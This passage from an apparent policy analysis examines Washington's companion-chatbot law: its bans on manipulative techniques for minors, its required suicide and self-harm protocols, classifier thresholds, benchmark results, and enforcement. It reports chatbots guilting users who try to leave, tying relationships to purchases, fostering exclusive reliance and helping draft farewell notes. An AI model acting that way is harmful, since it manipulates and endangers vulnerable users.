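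BakerHostetler says the law creates no duty to learn or verify a user's age. Pincus, usually a critic of the bill, praised legislators for avoiding age verification. If "knows" means actual knowledge, as he reads it, the law may even discourage companies from asking about age, because a company that never asks has less knowledge that could make it liable. The Reason Foundation's prediction is more convincing if courts read "knows" broadly. Teenagers often mention school, parents and birthdays, and a company that could be liable for overlooking those clues might prefer to check everyone's age once.

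Some of the amendments the committee considered on February 24 would have stopped operators from using sensitive personal data to infer age and required them to collect as little personal data as possible. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026) lists three amendments as adopted, three as failed and one as withdrawn. SB 5984 then died, and the law contains neither limit.

The Reason Foundation proposed a legal defense for good-faith operators, but it would have given them little protection from the vague rules, because the draft excluded violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques. An operator accused of "suggestive dialogue" or "excessive praise", the two phrases the group criticized most, couldn't have used the defense.

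CCIA predicts that companies will restrict or eliminate minors' access, even to useful or educational services. Character.AI has already done this, but it did so before Washington's bill existed, while families were suing it over children's deaths. The law may add to that pressure, though its softer "reasonable measures" wording and its exemption for classroom tools weaken CCIA's prediction. Companies that exclude minors also still have to check ages to identify them.

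Shutting minors out can hurt those who already depend on a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) lists access restrictions as one way such a relationship can end, and calls "healthy exit" an unsolved governance problem. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. Washington's law restricts what a chatbot can do when a minor tries to leave, but it has no rule for companies that suddenly cut off a minor's access.

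Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington suggested device-based protections to Sundberg, which could spare each chatbot company from working out a child's age itself. But if parents have to set up these protections, many won't, since only 37% of parents in the poll knew that their children used AI companions. Device-based protections also wouldn't change how a chatbot behaves with a teenager who gets past them. Sannon also suggested that some protections might apply to everyone.

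### Should the bans protect adults too?

Pincus and William Agnew both wanted the ban on manipulative techniques to cover adults. In a follow-up email to the House committee, Pincus cited a lawsuit over a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT taught him to trust nobody except ChatGPT. Agnew told the committee that his team had found severe harm among adults, specifically mentioning elderly people and people in crisis.

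Extending the ban would also protect more children. As Pincus pointed out, a minor gets no protection from these techniques if the operator of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know her age. The ninth grader with the false birth date may be in that position. If the ban covered everyone, the operator wouldn't need to know her age, so nobody would have to collect more data to learn it.

The experiments give little support to the argument that adults can recognize manipulation and leave, because everyone the tactics held back was an adult. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who identified a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them. In his testimony to the Senate committee, Pincus also disputed the claim that such a ban would be unprecedented. He noted that Washington's health privacy law already defines "deceptive design", and that modern privacy laws forbid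 companies to use deceptive techniques to get consent.

The better objection is that adults are entitled to want some of the things on the list. Pincus proposed moving the whole ban, including the part on mimicking romance, into a section that covers all users. Romantic companion apps for adults could then hardly have operated in Washington. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants valued these relationships. One, who is autistic, said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Part of its appeal, though, was an invented life story in which it was autistic too and had had similar trouble with its family.

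Legislators could have banned some of the listed techniques for everyone and the rest only for minors. There is a strong case for banning chatbots from threatening to fall apart when any user logs off, or telling any user that the relationship depends on a purchase. An adult who chooses a romantic chatbot loses nothing worth having without those two techniques, and the research on goodbyes supports banning the first more strongly for adults than for the minors the law protects. The case for banning romance and praise for everyone is weaker, because an adult may reasonably ask for both.

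The legislature kept all eight for minors only. The Nexus of Privacy, Pincus's newsletter, called the result "a wasted opportunity at best" and expressed concern that other states would use the law as a template.

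## The required protocol for suicidal and self-harming users

The ban on manipulative techniques doesn't cover most adults, but the law's rules on suicide and self-harm cover users of every age, whether or not the operator knows their age. Under the Washington State Legislature's final text, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it "maintains and implements" a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm among its users. A written protocol is therefore not enough unless the operator also puts it into practice.

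### What the protocol must contain

The protocol must include reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan) or self-harm, "including eating disorders". The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, whether or not the person wants to die. Eating disorders don't fit that definition well, because someone who has one usually isn't trying to cause an injury. BakerHostetler, writing for Mondaq, takes the mention of eating disorders as a sign that self-harm has an unusually wide meaning, and tells operators to consider psychological and emotional harm too. That probably goes too far, since the general definition is still limited to self-injury.

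The protocol must also include reasonable measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm", but this part doesn't mention eating disorders. A company whose chatbot coached a 16-year-old in extreme dieting could therefore argue that dieting isn't self-injury. A plaintiff would reply that the law treats eating disorders as a kind of self-harm a few lines earlier, and that "self-harm" should mean the same thing in both places. The plaintiff has the better argument, but legislators could have avoided the dispute by including eating disorders in the definition of self-harm.

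The content rule applies to everything the chatbot writes, not only to conversations the operator has flagged. It has no exception for fiction or research. But the words "how to" leave room for a story in which a character dies by suicide, if it gives no instructions, and for an answer to a parent's question about warning signs.

When the operator detects that a user may be suicidal or self-harming, it must refer them to appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The referral can be automatic, so a banner with 988, the number of the US suicide and crisis line, would probably be enough. The law doesn't require the operator to tell a parent, call the police or put the user in touch with a person. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that called the police or connected users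 directly to human support over self-harm. They add that such steps can backfire because some people avoid even helplines for fear of the police or of being put in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

### How detection works

Large companies generally train the chatbot's own model to detect distress and recommend help in its reply. Some also run a classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that looks for moments when a user might need more support. It flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centered on suicide or self-harm, and the app then shows a banner that directs the user to a helpline.

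A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which the score triggers a response. Suppose "I can't do this anymore" scores 40 out of 100. With a threshold of 30, the banner appears for both a suicidal user and a student frustrated with calculus, while with a threshold of 60 it appears for neither. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT sometimes produced content that the company should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds.

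Many of the signs are indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others among the things suicidal people express. The best predictors are past suicide attempts and self-harm, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Washington's law helps operators by requiring them only to identify expressions of suicidal thoughts, not to predict who will act on them.

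Long conversations make detection harder because the meaning of a message can depend on something the user wrote an hour or a week earlier, and a classifier that reads only the latest message will miss the connection. Long conversations also make the chatbot's replies less reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might recommend a hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later.

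Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The longer tests also used different and more ambiguous scenarios, so length may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI has since tried to give ChatGPT more context. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. In the company's tests, the changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries also require OpenAI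 to keep notes on some users' moments of distress. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but Washington's law doesn't require either limit.

### How many flagged users are really at risk?

Most users aren't suicidal, so even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Seattle Times story in Government Technology.

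Among one million users, 1,500 would be at risk in this sense and 998,500 would not. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would sort them in one week at three thresholds. The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI, but the detection and false-alarm rates are assumptions.

| Threshold | At-risk users it detects (assumed) | Other users it flags (assumed) | Correct flags | False alarms | At-risk users missed | Share of flagged users at risk |
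|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 1,425 | 49,925 | 75 | 2.8% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 11.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 600 | 47.4% |

At the middle threshold, the classifier flags 1,350 at-risk users and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of flagged users are at risk. Detecting 99% of at-risk users instead of 90%, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise that share only to 13%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more, but if the company does this by raising the threshold, the classifier will miss more at-risk users.

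The result also depends on who counts as at risk. Washington's law covers self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which are more common than explicit planning. If 1% of users belonged in that wider group, nearly half of the flags at the middle threshold would be correct. An app that attracts lonely or depressed people might have an even higher rate. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is also uncertain, because the company has to find these rare conversations with imperfect tools.

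A false-alarm rate of 1% per user requires a much lower error rate per message, because every message is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 9.5% of users who send 100 harmless messages a week will get at least one false alarm that week.

Mistakes like these are tolerable when the only consequence is a banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the company would rather offer them help they don't need than miss someone who could use it, and that they can dismiss the banner. Flags with the same error rates would be a terrible basis for sending police to people's homes. Even a correct flag doesn't mean a person is about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, that only three or four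 of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### How chatbots answer suicidal users

The most relevant recent test is *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo et al., 2026), which reports 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements written by clinicians, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

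Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource. After the first refusal, the chatbots behaved very differently.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals (share of conversations) | Asked about safety (share of replies after a refusal) | Recommended help again after the change of subject (share of conversations) |
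|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |

In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. It isn't clear that this made the newer versions worse, since nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral after one refusal but kept asking about safety. Nearly all the chatbots failed to explore why users refused help. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting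 it.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. With a minor, that could come close to the banned technique of promoting exclusive reliance on the chatbot. Otherwise, Washington's law requires a referral but no particular response if the user refuses it, whereas Oregon's law requires further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. In this test, all 17 chatbots did what Washington requires when a user was explicit.

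The script made detection easy, though, because the user stated the problem plainly at the start. The researchers also tested the models without the hidden instructions and banners that a consumer app may add. Risk is harder to detect when a user only hints at suicide. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role plays that clinicians designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

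*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of the help in more detail. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, including some about eating disorders, and specified what a good reply should contain. The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harmful content (a median of 94.5%) than at calming the situation (46%). Replies to users under 18 scored about the same as replies to adults.

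When a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step toward help 35.3% of the time. In a check of 200 of these cases, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often an incomplete or generic one. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh. The scores are therefore better for finding particular weaknesses than for ranking products.

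A model with a content filter returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user became more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A company could count these empty responses as successful blocks, but they don't give the user a referral, which the law requires if the user has expressed suicidal thoughts.

A referral can also appear next to harmful content. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. It found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, a large improvement over GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. But some of these models still helped with farewell notes, or with fiction that seemed to be about the user's own death. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the same reply may both urge the user to seek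 support and supply what they asked for.

Washington's content rule may not cover a farewell note that a chatbot writes for a user. A note to the user's parents doesn't describe how to commit self-harm, and a company could argue that writing one on request doesn't encourage it. A plaintiff could answer that helping someone prepare for death is a form of encouragement, particularly if the user has already mentioned suicide. Including a referral in the same message wouldn't by itself satisfy the content rule, because the duty to prevent harmful content is separate from the duty to refer.

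### Does a referral help?

Most people who see a crisis number probably don't call it. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline has an anonymous online test of how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are, which about 3,800 people complete each month. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had already found a suicide prevention website, so a companion app's banner may do no better.

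Referrals from human counselors seem to work more often. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a US study in which about 42% of 654 hotline callers followed through on a counselor's referral to health care. The rate was 76.7% among callers already in treatment but 26.1% among the rest, who arguably needed the referral more. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, a study of the German service krisenchat, reports that 120 of 247 young users (48.6%) said they had contacted the service or person a counselor recommended.

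The gap between 10% and 40% or more doesn't measure the advantage of a human over a banner, because the callers had already sought help from a person and the studies counted different things. Still, Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider connects the patient directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. They also distinguish telling someone to call 988 from making a safety plan, a written list of the person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Washington's law doesn't require a warm handoff or a safety plan.

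Some users turn to a chatbot to avoid the services it recommends. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots during a mental health crisis, quotes a complaint that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". Many respondents were wary of human help, but a substantial number took a constructive step after the conversation, such as seeking professional or peer support or using a coping strategy of their own. Users could lose that benefit if the chatbot shows a helpline number and then ends the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that withdrawing from the conversation may leave people feeling abandoned and discourage them from seeking help again.

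None of this shows whether chatbot referrals prevent suicides. Requiring a banner is sensible because it barely inconveniences the user, and even a small response rate could matter when a million people see it. But the evidence doesn't support treating a referral as proof that the user got help.

### What the published count would show

The operator must publish the details of its protocol, and the number of "crisis referral notifications" it issued in the previous calendar year, on its website and in any app that offers the chatbot. Anthropic already has a public protocol, which describes automated detection, a banner with regional helplines and regular evaluation, but gives no referral count, threshold or error rates and doesn't mention eating disorders. The law doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A description this general might satisfy it, but wouldn't let a parent compare two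 products.

The law doesn't define the notifications that companies must count. A notification could be a banner or any sentence in a reply that recommends a hotline. Anthropic says Claude's banner, once shown, doesn't reappear for about two hours. A chatbot that repeats its referral as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in the test by Nepal and colleagues would recommend help about 11 times in one scripted conversation before the subject changed. If each recommendation counts, one distressed user would add 11 notifications to the company's total. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a single teenager could add over 100.

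A high count could mean that a company has many suicidal users, a sensitive classifier, a chatbot that repeats itself or a lot of customers. A low count could mean that few users are in danger or that the company fails to notice them. In the base-rate example, the same million people generate 51,350 flags at the low threshold and 1,899 at the high one, a 27-fold difference. The high threshold produces the more reassuring count but misses 600 at-risk users, compared with 75 at the low threshold.

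If reporters and parents treat a high count of referrals as a sign of a dangerous product, companies could be tempted to raise the threshold for referring users, since that is the easiest way to lower the count. The count would be much more informative alongside the number of users, the number of different people who received a referral, and the results of tests for missed cases. The law requires none of these. It also leaves unclear whether the count should cover users in Washington, in the United States or everywhere.

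The number still has some use. A report of zero referrals from a popular companion app would be worth investigating, as would a sudden change from one year to the next if the company's methods and user base had stayed steady.

### The first report

Read literally, the law requires operators to publish a count of the previous year's referrals starting January 1, 2027, so the first count would cover 2026, before the law was in force. BakerHostetler, writing in Mondaq, considers it unclear whether operators must include referrals from before the law took effect. The law doesn't delay the first count, and publishing a total for 2026 doesn't penalize anyone for what they did that year. One could still argue that operators should publish the protocol on the first day but wait until January 2028 to publish their first count, which would cover 2027. That would spare them from producing records that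 Washington never told them to keep.

A company that has a 2026 figure would be safer publishing it and explaining what it counted. Some companies should already have one, since California's law was in force throughout 2026 and also requires companion chatbot operators to publish referral data. A company that began counting in July could publish the total as a half-year figure. A company that launches its chatbot in 2027 can truthfully report zero.

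Counting referrals for 2026 will be harder for a company that kept no tally. Records of when a banner appeared may be easy to add up, but to find every referral in a chatbot's replies, the company would have to search a year of private conversations, if it still has them. It might reasonably publish an estimate or state that it has no reliable figure.

If the sale of Character.AI closes on schedule, the buyer will be running the platform when the law takes effect. On the literal reading, the buyer's first count would cover a year in which another company ran the chatbots.

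## How the law is enforced and what it may cost small developers

The law is enforced through Washington's Consumer Protection Act, a 1961 statute that also covers car repairs, debt collection and much else. Enforcement begins after a company has broken the rules, and no state agency will inspect a chatbot's notices or crisis protocol before the chatbot reaches users in Washington. According to the law firm Beresford Booth's *Damages And Attorney's Fees Under The Washington Consumer Protection Act*, the statute replaced the principle of "buyer beware" with a standard of fair and honest dealing.

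One short section connects the chatbot law to that statute. In it, the Legislature declared that the practices the law covers vitally affect the public interest, and that any violation is "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce". An operator that skips a required notice has therefore committed such an act, even if the user knew all along that the chatbot was a machine.

The attorney general can sue violators on behalf of the state, and people who lost money because of a violation can sue for themselves. The chatbot law sets no penalties or damages of its own, so the amounts come from the Consumer Protection Act.

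### What the attorney general can do

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW*, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, return money to the people who lost it and impose penalties. The office can also demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a court approves, it can settle a case by accepting a company's formal promise to stop. Such a promise doesn't count as an admission, so it may be the best outcome available to a small company that made an honest mistake.

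Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140 Civil penalties*, a court can impose up to $7,500 for each violation and up to $125,000 for breaking an injunction. As attorney general, Ferguson requested the 2021 bill that raised the maximum for each violation from $2,000, where it had stood since 1970, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The office must review the amounts every five years, and the next review is due by December 1, 2027, eleven months after the chatbot law takes effect.

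Unlawful practices that target or affect people based on characteristics such as age also carry an enhanced penalty of $5,000. A talking toy that uses guilt to keep six-year-olds chatting would seem to qualify. It's less clear that a general assistant would qualify if it manipulates users of all ages, including teenagers.

The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the chatbot law doesn't specify. Suppose a broken timer means that 200 known minors each miss three hourly notices in one evening. If every missed notice is a violation, the maximum basic penalty is $4.5 million. If each minor counts once, it is $1.5 million, and if the broken timer is a single violation, it is $7,500. A judge is unlikely to impose millions of dollars for one evening's failure, but the chatbot law doesn't rule out the higher counts.

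A company has a better argument that it committed few violations under the rules that require "reasonable measures", because the violation is arguably the failure to take those measures, and the individual messages are only evidence of that failure.

The state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, which matters a great deal when a chatbot is free. But a representative of the attorney general's office told the House committee in February that the office can act only in cases of public interest, according to Citizen Portal. The office will also have to find many violations itself. The law requires operators to publish yearly referral counts but not to send them to the attorney general, although Citizen Portal's machine-written account of the January committee vote mentions a requirement to send them.

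Penalties also do little against a company that can't pay. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced in *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* that Attorney General Nick Brown and a bipartisan group of other states had filed a notice in the case. They raised concerns about harm to children and asked for protections in any sale of the business.

### What a private plaintiff has to prove

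The Washington Supreme Court set out the five elements of any private claim under the Consumer Protection Act in *Hangman Ridge Training Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance* (1986). Terms.Law's *Washington Auto Repair Shop Ripped You Off* lists the same five for customers of dishonest mechanics.

| Element | Does the chatbot law settle it? |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Yes, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
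| In trade or commerce | Yes, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
| An effect on the public interest | Yes |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | No |
| The act caused the injury | No |

Proving a violation can still take a lot of work. A missing notice is easy to show, but a plaintiff who complains about manipulative replies has to show that the operator's measures to prevent them weren't reasonable. That probably requires getting the operator's test results and internal messages.

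The fourth element excludes much of the harm that led to the law. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090 Civil action for damages* allows a person to sue only if "injured in his or her business or property". The statute sets no minimum loss, but a child's depression or a parent's grief doesn't count as an injury to business or property.

The leading case on this point is *Ambach v. French* (2009), in which a patient sued her surgeon after complications from a shoulder operation. She argued in part that he had recommended expensive surgery over cheaper treatment, so she had lost money as well as her health. The Washington Supreme Court rejected her consumer protection claim. It held that personal injury isn't injury to business or property, and that the cost of the operation was part of the personal injury.

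Sanford considerably overstated the bill's reach in March by reporting that it would let anyone sue if they felt a company wasn't complying. If a free chatbot manipulates a 14-year-old and the family never spends anything on it, the parents probably can't sue under this law. They also can't get an order telling the company to stop, because a private plaintiff needs the same kind of injury to ask for one as to sue for damages.

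A business might be able to sue, though. The chatbot law also classifies a violation as an unfair method of competition, so a company that follows the rules could claim that it lost customers to a rival that used banned techniques. It would struggle to prove which customers left because of those techniques, but losing customers is at least the kind of injury that could support a suit.

A plaintiff who wins can recover actual damages, which have no upper limit, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge may also increase the award to as much as three times the actual damages. As Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* points out, the statute's $25,000 limit applies only to the increase. The limit therefore matters only when actual damages exceed $12,500. Someone who lost $20,000 could receive at most $45,000, instead of the $60,000 that full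 tripling would give.

Unlike Oregon's chatbot law, Washington's doesn't guarantee a minimum payment. The Legislature has included one in another consumer law, which lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

### A family with a subscription

Suppose a mother in Spokane pays $10 a month throughout 2027 for her 15-year-old son to use a companion app. The operator knows his age but has done almost nothing to prevent manipulation. The chatbot tells him that their relationship won't last unless he buys it virtual gifts, and the operator charges his mother's card $60. When he tries to log off, the chatbot pleads with him to stay. He becomes severely depressed, and his mother pays $8,000 for treatment.

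| Loss | Under the chatbot law | Under another kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| $60 in virtual gifts | Probably recoverable | Possibly |
| $120 in subscription fees | Arguable | Possibly |
| $8,000 for treatment | Probably not recoverable | Negligence or product liability |
| The son's suffering | Not recoverable | Negligence or product liability |

Her best claim is about the gifts. Asking a minor to buy things to keep a relationship is one of the eight listed techniques, and it led directly to the $60 payment. She would have lost that money even if her son had stayed well, so the loss doesn't depend on a personal injury.

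Whether the mother could recover the subscription fee is a harder question. The company would cite *Ambach* and argue that the fee, like the cost of the surgery in that case, was just the price of the service that allegedly caused the injury. The mother could answer that the operator had no right to run the product that way for a child, so she overpaid whether or not he became ill. She would also have to show that the violation caused the loss, for instance by testifying that she would have canceled if she had known how the chatbot treated him. That testimony would be much less believable if the only violation were a missing hourly notice.

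If she wins on both, her actual damages are $180, and the judge could raise the award to $540. If her lawyer worked sixty hours at $400 an hour, the fee would be $24,000, and the company would have to pay whatever part of it the judge found reasonable. A lawyer would have little reason to take a $180 case without this fee requirement, but it also makes the fee the main financial threat to the company, unless thousands of subscribers sue together.

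The attorney general could also sue over the same conduct and ask for the family's money back, but any penalty would go to the state.

The family would need a claim such as negligence or product liability to get compensation for the treatment and the suffering. If the son had died, they could sue for wrongful death. Such suits don't depend on the chatbot law, and the dozens that OPB counted were all filed before it takes effect. But the law may help these plaintiffs indirectly, because another Washington statute, RCW 5.40.050, lets a jury treat the breach of a statutory duty as evidence of negligence. A breach generally isn't enough to prove negligence by itself, but a family could cite the missing safeguards in an injury case, where the damages might be in the millions.

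### The fight over private lawsuits

The January debate was mostly about who should be allowed to sue. Industry groups treated the private claim as a serious danger and supporters thought it vital, but nobody seems to have discussed at length how narrow it is.

On January 23, Representative Barnard proposed an amendment under which only the attorney general could enforce the bill. According to Citizen Portal, Barnard said the amendment would prevent many weak private lawsuits that could burden the courts, while the attorney general's office would still hold companies accountable. The committee rejected the amendment on a voice vote. The day before, Pincus had urged members to reject both it and Barnard's rewrite of the whole bill, because he thought each would weaken enforcement against companies that ignore the law when they expect to get away with it.

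Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told the House committee that letting individuals sue would expose companies to "sweeping liability". According to the Washington State Standard, she also said the approach could reduce access to helpful tools without making people much safer, and asked for safeguards aimed at "truly high-risk uses". A month later, TechNet's Rose Feliciano raised concerns about private suits but did not oppose the bill.

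CCIA objected to enforcement through the Consumer Protection Act in general. It warned of frivolous litigation in its letter, but the specific risk it described in the section on enforcement was civil penalties based on ambiguous standards. Only the state can seek those penalties, so Barnard's amendment wouldn't have removed that risk. The most a company could owe is also higher in a suit by the attorney general than in a private suit.

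The bill's sponsors defended private suits. Senator Wellman told the Seattle Times, in a story reprinted by Government Technology, that parents should be able to act even when their case isn't big enough for the attorney general's office. Representative Callan added that the office faces a higher barrier to acting than an individual does. They were right that the office will pass over many cases. But parents can sue under this law only if they have lost money, and the most serious cases often involve other kinds of harm.

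Supporters also argued that the state couldn't afford to enforce the law alone. Pincus cited the attorney general's budget constraints, and Sundberg reported that removing private suits from the session's AI bills could make them more expensive for the state. Neither estimated the cost. Representative Ryu, the committee's chair, made the same point about HB 2157, her bill on algorithmic discrimination. The attorney general's office wanted to be its only enforcer, but she said this would cost too much in a difficult budget year.

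Ryu's solution was to let individuals sue for a court order but not for damages. That would have been a reasonable compromise for the chatbot law too, particularly if the legislature had also dropped the requirement to show a financial loss. Parents could then have made a company fix a dangerous free chatbot, and a small developer wouldn't have faced a claim for triple damages. Legal fees could still have been a problem for the developer, depending on who had to pay them.

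### What happened under My Health My Data

Washington's 2023 law on consumer health information, My Health My Data, also treats violations as violations of the Consumer Protection Act and lets individuals sue. Pinto and Nalaschi wrote in March 2026 that many people had expected it to produce a lot of lawsuits, but that these had "yet to materialize".

This is the best available evidence against the prediction of a flood of lawsuits. The injury requirement may be part of the reason, since a company can misuse someone's health data without causing them any financial loss. The same requirement will stop many chatbot claims.

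The comparison is imperfect because parents can read a chat log, whereas a person may never learn that an app shared their data, and because several law firms already specialize in suing chatbot companies. Those firms will probably add a claim under the new law to suits they would have filed anyway, especially when the family paid for the product. Many cases may therefore include a claim under this law, even if few are based on it alone.

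Court records also leave out disputes that end before anyone sues. A lawyer can send a letter that demands a few thousand dollars and mentions attorney's fees, and a small company may pay without testing whether the claim is valid. The number of lawsuits under My Health My Data therefore doesn't show how often this has happened.

### What a small developer has to do

Reporters who covered the January hearings quoted no independent developers, and trade groups made the case for them. CCIA represents mostly large companies, but its warning that the legal risk could drive companies, especially smaller ones, out of Washington is sensible, because much of the work of complying with a law costs about the same for 500 users as for five million.

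The developer of the one-person wellness app described earlier would have these tasks.

| Task | Standard in the law | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the app is a companion chatbot | Vague definition, no agency guidance | May need a lawyer |
| Show the notices on time | Strict | Low: a timer and a line of text |
| Stop the chatbot from claiming to be human | Reasonable measures | Moderate: instructions and testing |
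| Protect known minors from sexual content and manipulation | Reasonable measures | High if teenagers use the app |
| Detect suicidal or self-harming users | Reasonable methods | High, unless a supplier's tool works well |
| Refer those users to crisis services | Strict | Low once the app has detected them |
| Prevent content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it | Reasonable measures | Moderate to high |
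| Publish the protocol and the yearly count of referrals | Strict | Low if the app keeps a tally from the start |

The law is easier on small firms than the trade groups suggested, because most of the strict duties cost little to meet and most of the expensive ones require only what is reasonable. A court could decide that a developer working alone has done enough by using a well-tested model, adding clear instructions and checking some conversations each month, while expecting much more from OpenAI. But the law doesn't list a company's size or budget as a factor, so the developer can't be sure of that.

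Leading models already recommend outside help when a user clearly expresses suicidal thoughts, which also leaves less work for developers who build on them. Developers still have to check that their app's own instructions haven't weakened this safeguard or made the model less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

Suppose the app has 500 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, which brings in $60,000 a year. If legal advice and programming cost $15,000, complying takes 25% of that revenue. A company with five million subscribers at the same price could spend a hundred times as much and use only 0.25% of its revenue. These costs are invented, but the difference in proportion would be similar at other prices.

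The developer might consider blocking Washington instead. About one American in 40 lives there, so the app would lose roughly a dozen subscribers and $1,500 a year. If Washington were the only state with such a law, leaving would be cheaper than spending $15,000. But Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Roughly three in ten Americans live in those states, so leaving all of them would cost the developer about $18,000 a year. The other states' laws therefore make CCIA's prediction that companies will abandon Washington less likely to come true, but they also add legal work because their requirements differ.

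A developer could also remove the app's memory, so that it may no longer be able to sustain a relationship. That would probably be the cheapest option, but users of a wellness app want it to remember how their last week went.

### Should small companies be exempt?

The law has no size threshold, unlike two other AI bills from the same session. HB 1170, on labeling AI-generated media, applied to companies with more than a million users, and HB 2157 to businesses with more than $100,000 in annual revenue. HB 1170 also became law, and Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) describes it as binding large AI companies only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable."

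A general exemption for small developers of companion chatbots would be a mistake. A suicidal teenager needs a crisis referral just as much from an app with 300 users as from ChatGPT, and an obscure app may attract fewer complaints and less attention from reporters. An exemption would also reward companies that split one product into many small ones.

Exempting small companies from publishing their referral counts is easier to justify. The public learns almost nothing when a tiny app reports two referrals, and if the app's users know one another, they might be able to guess who was in trouble.

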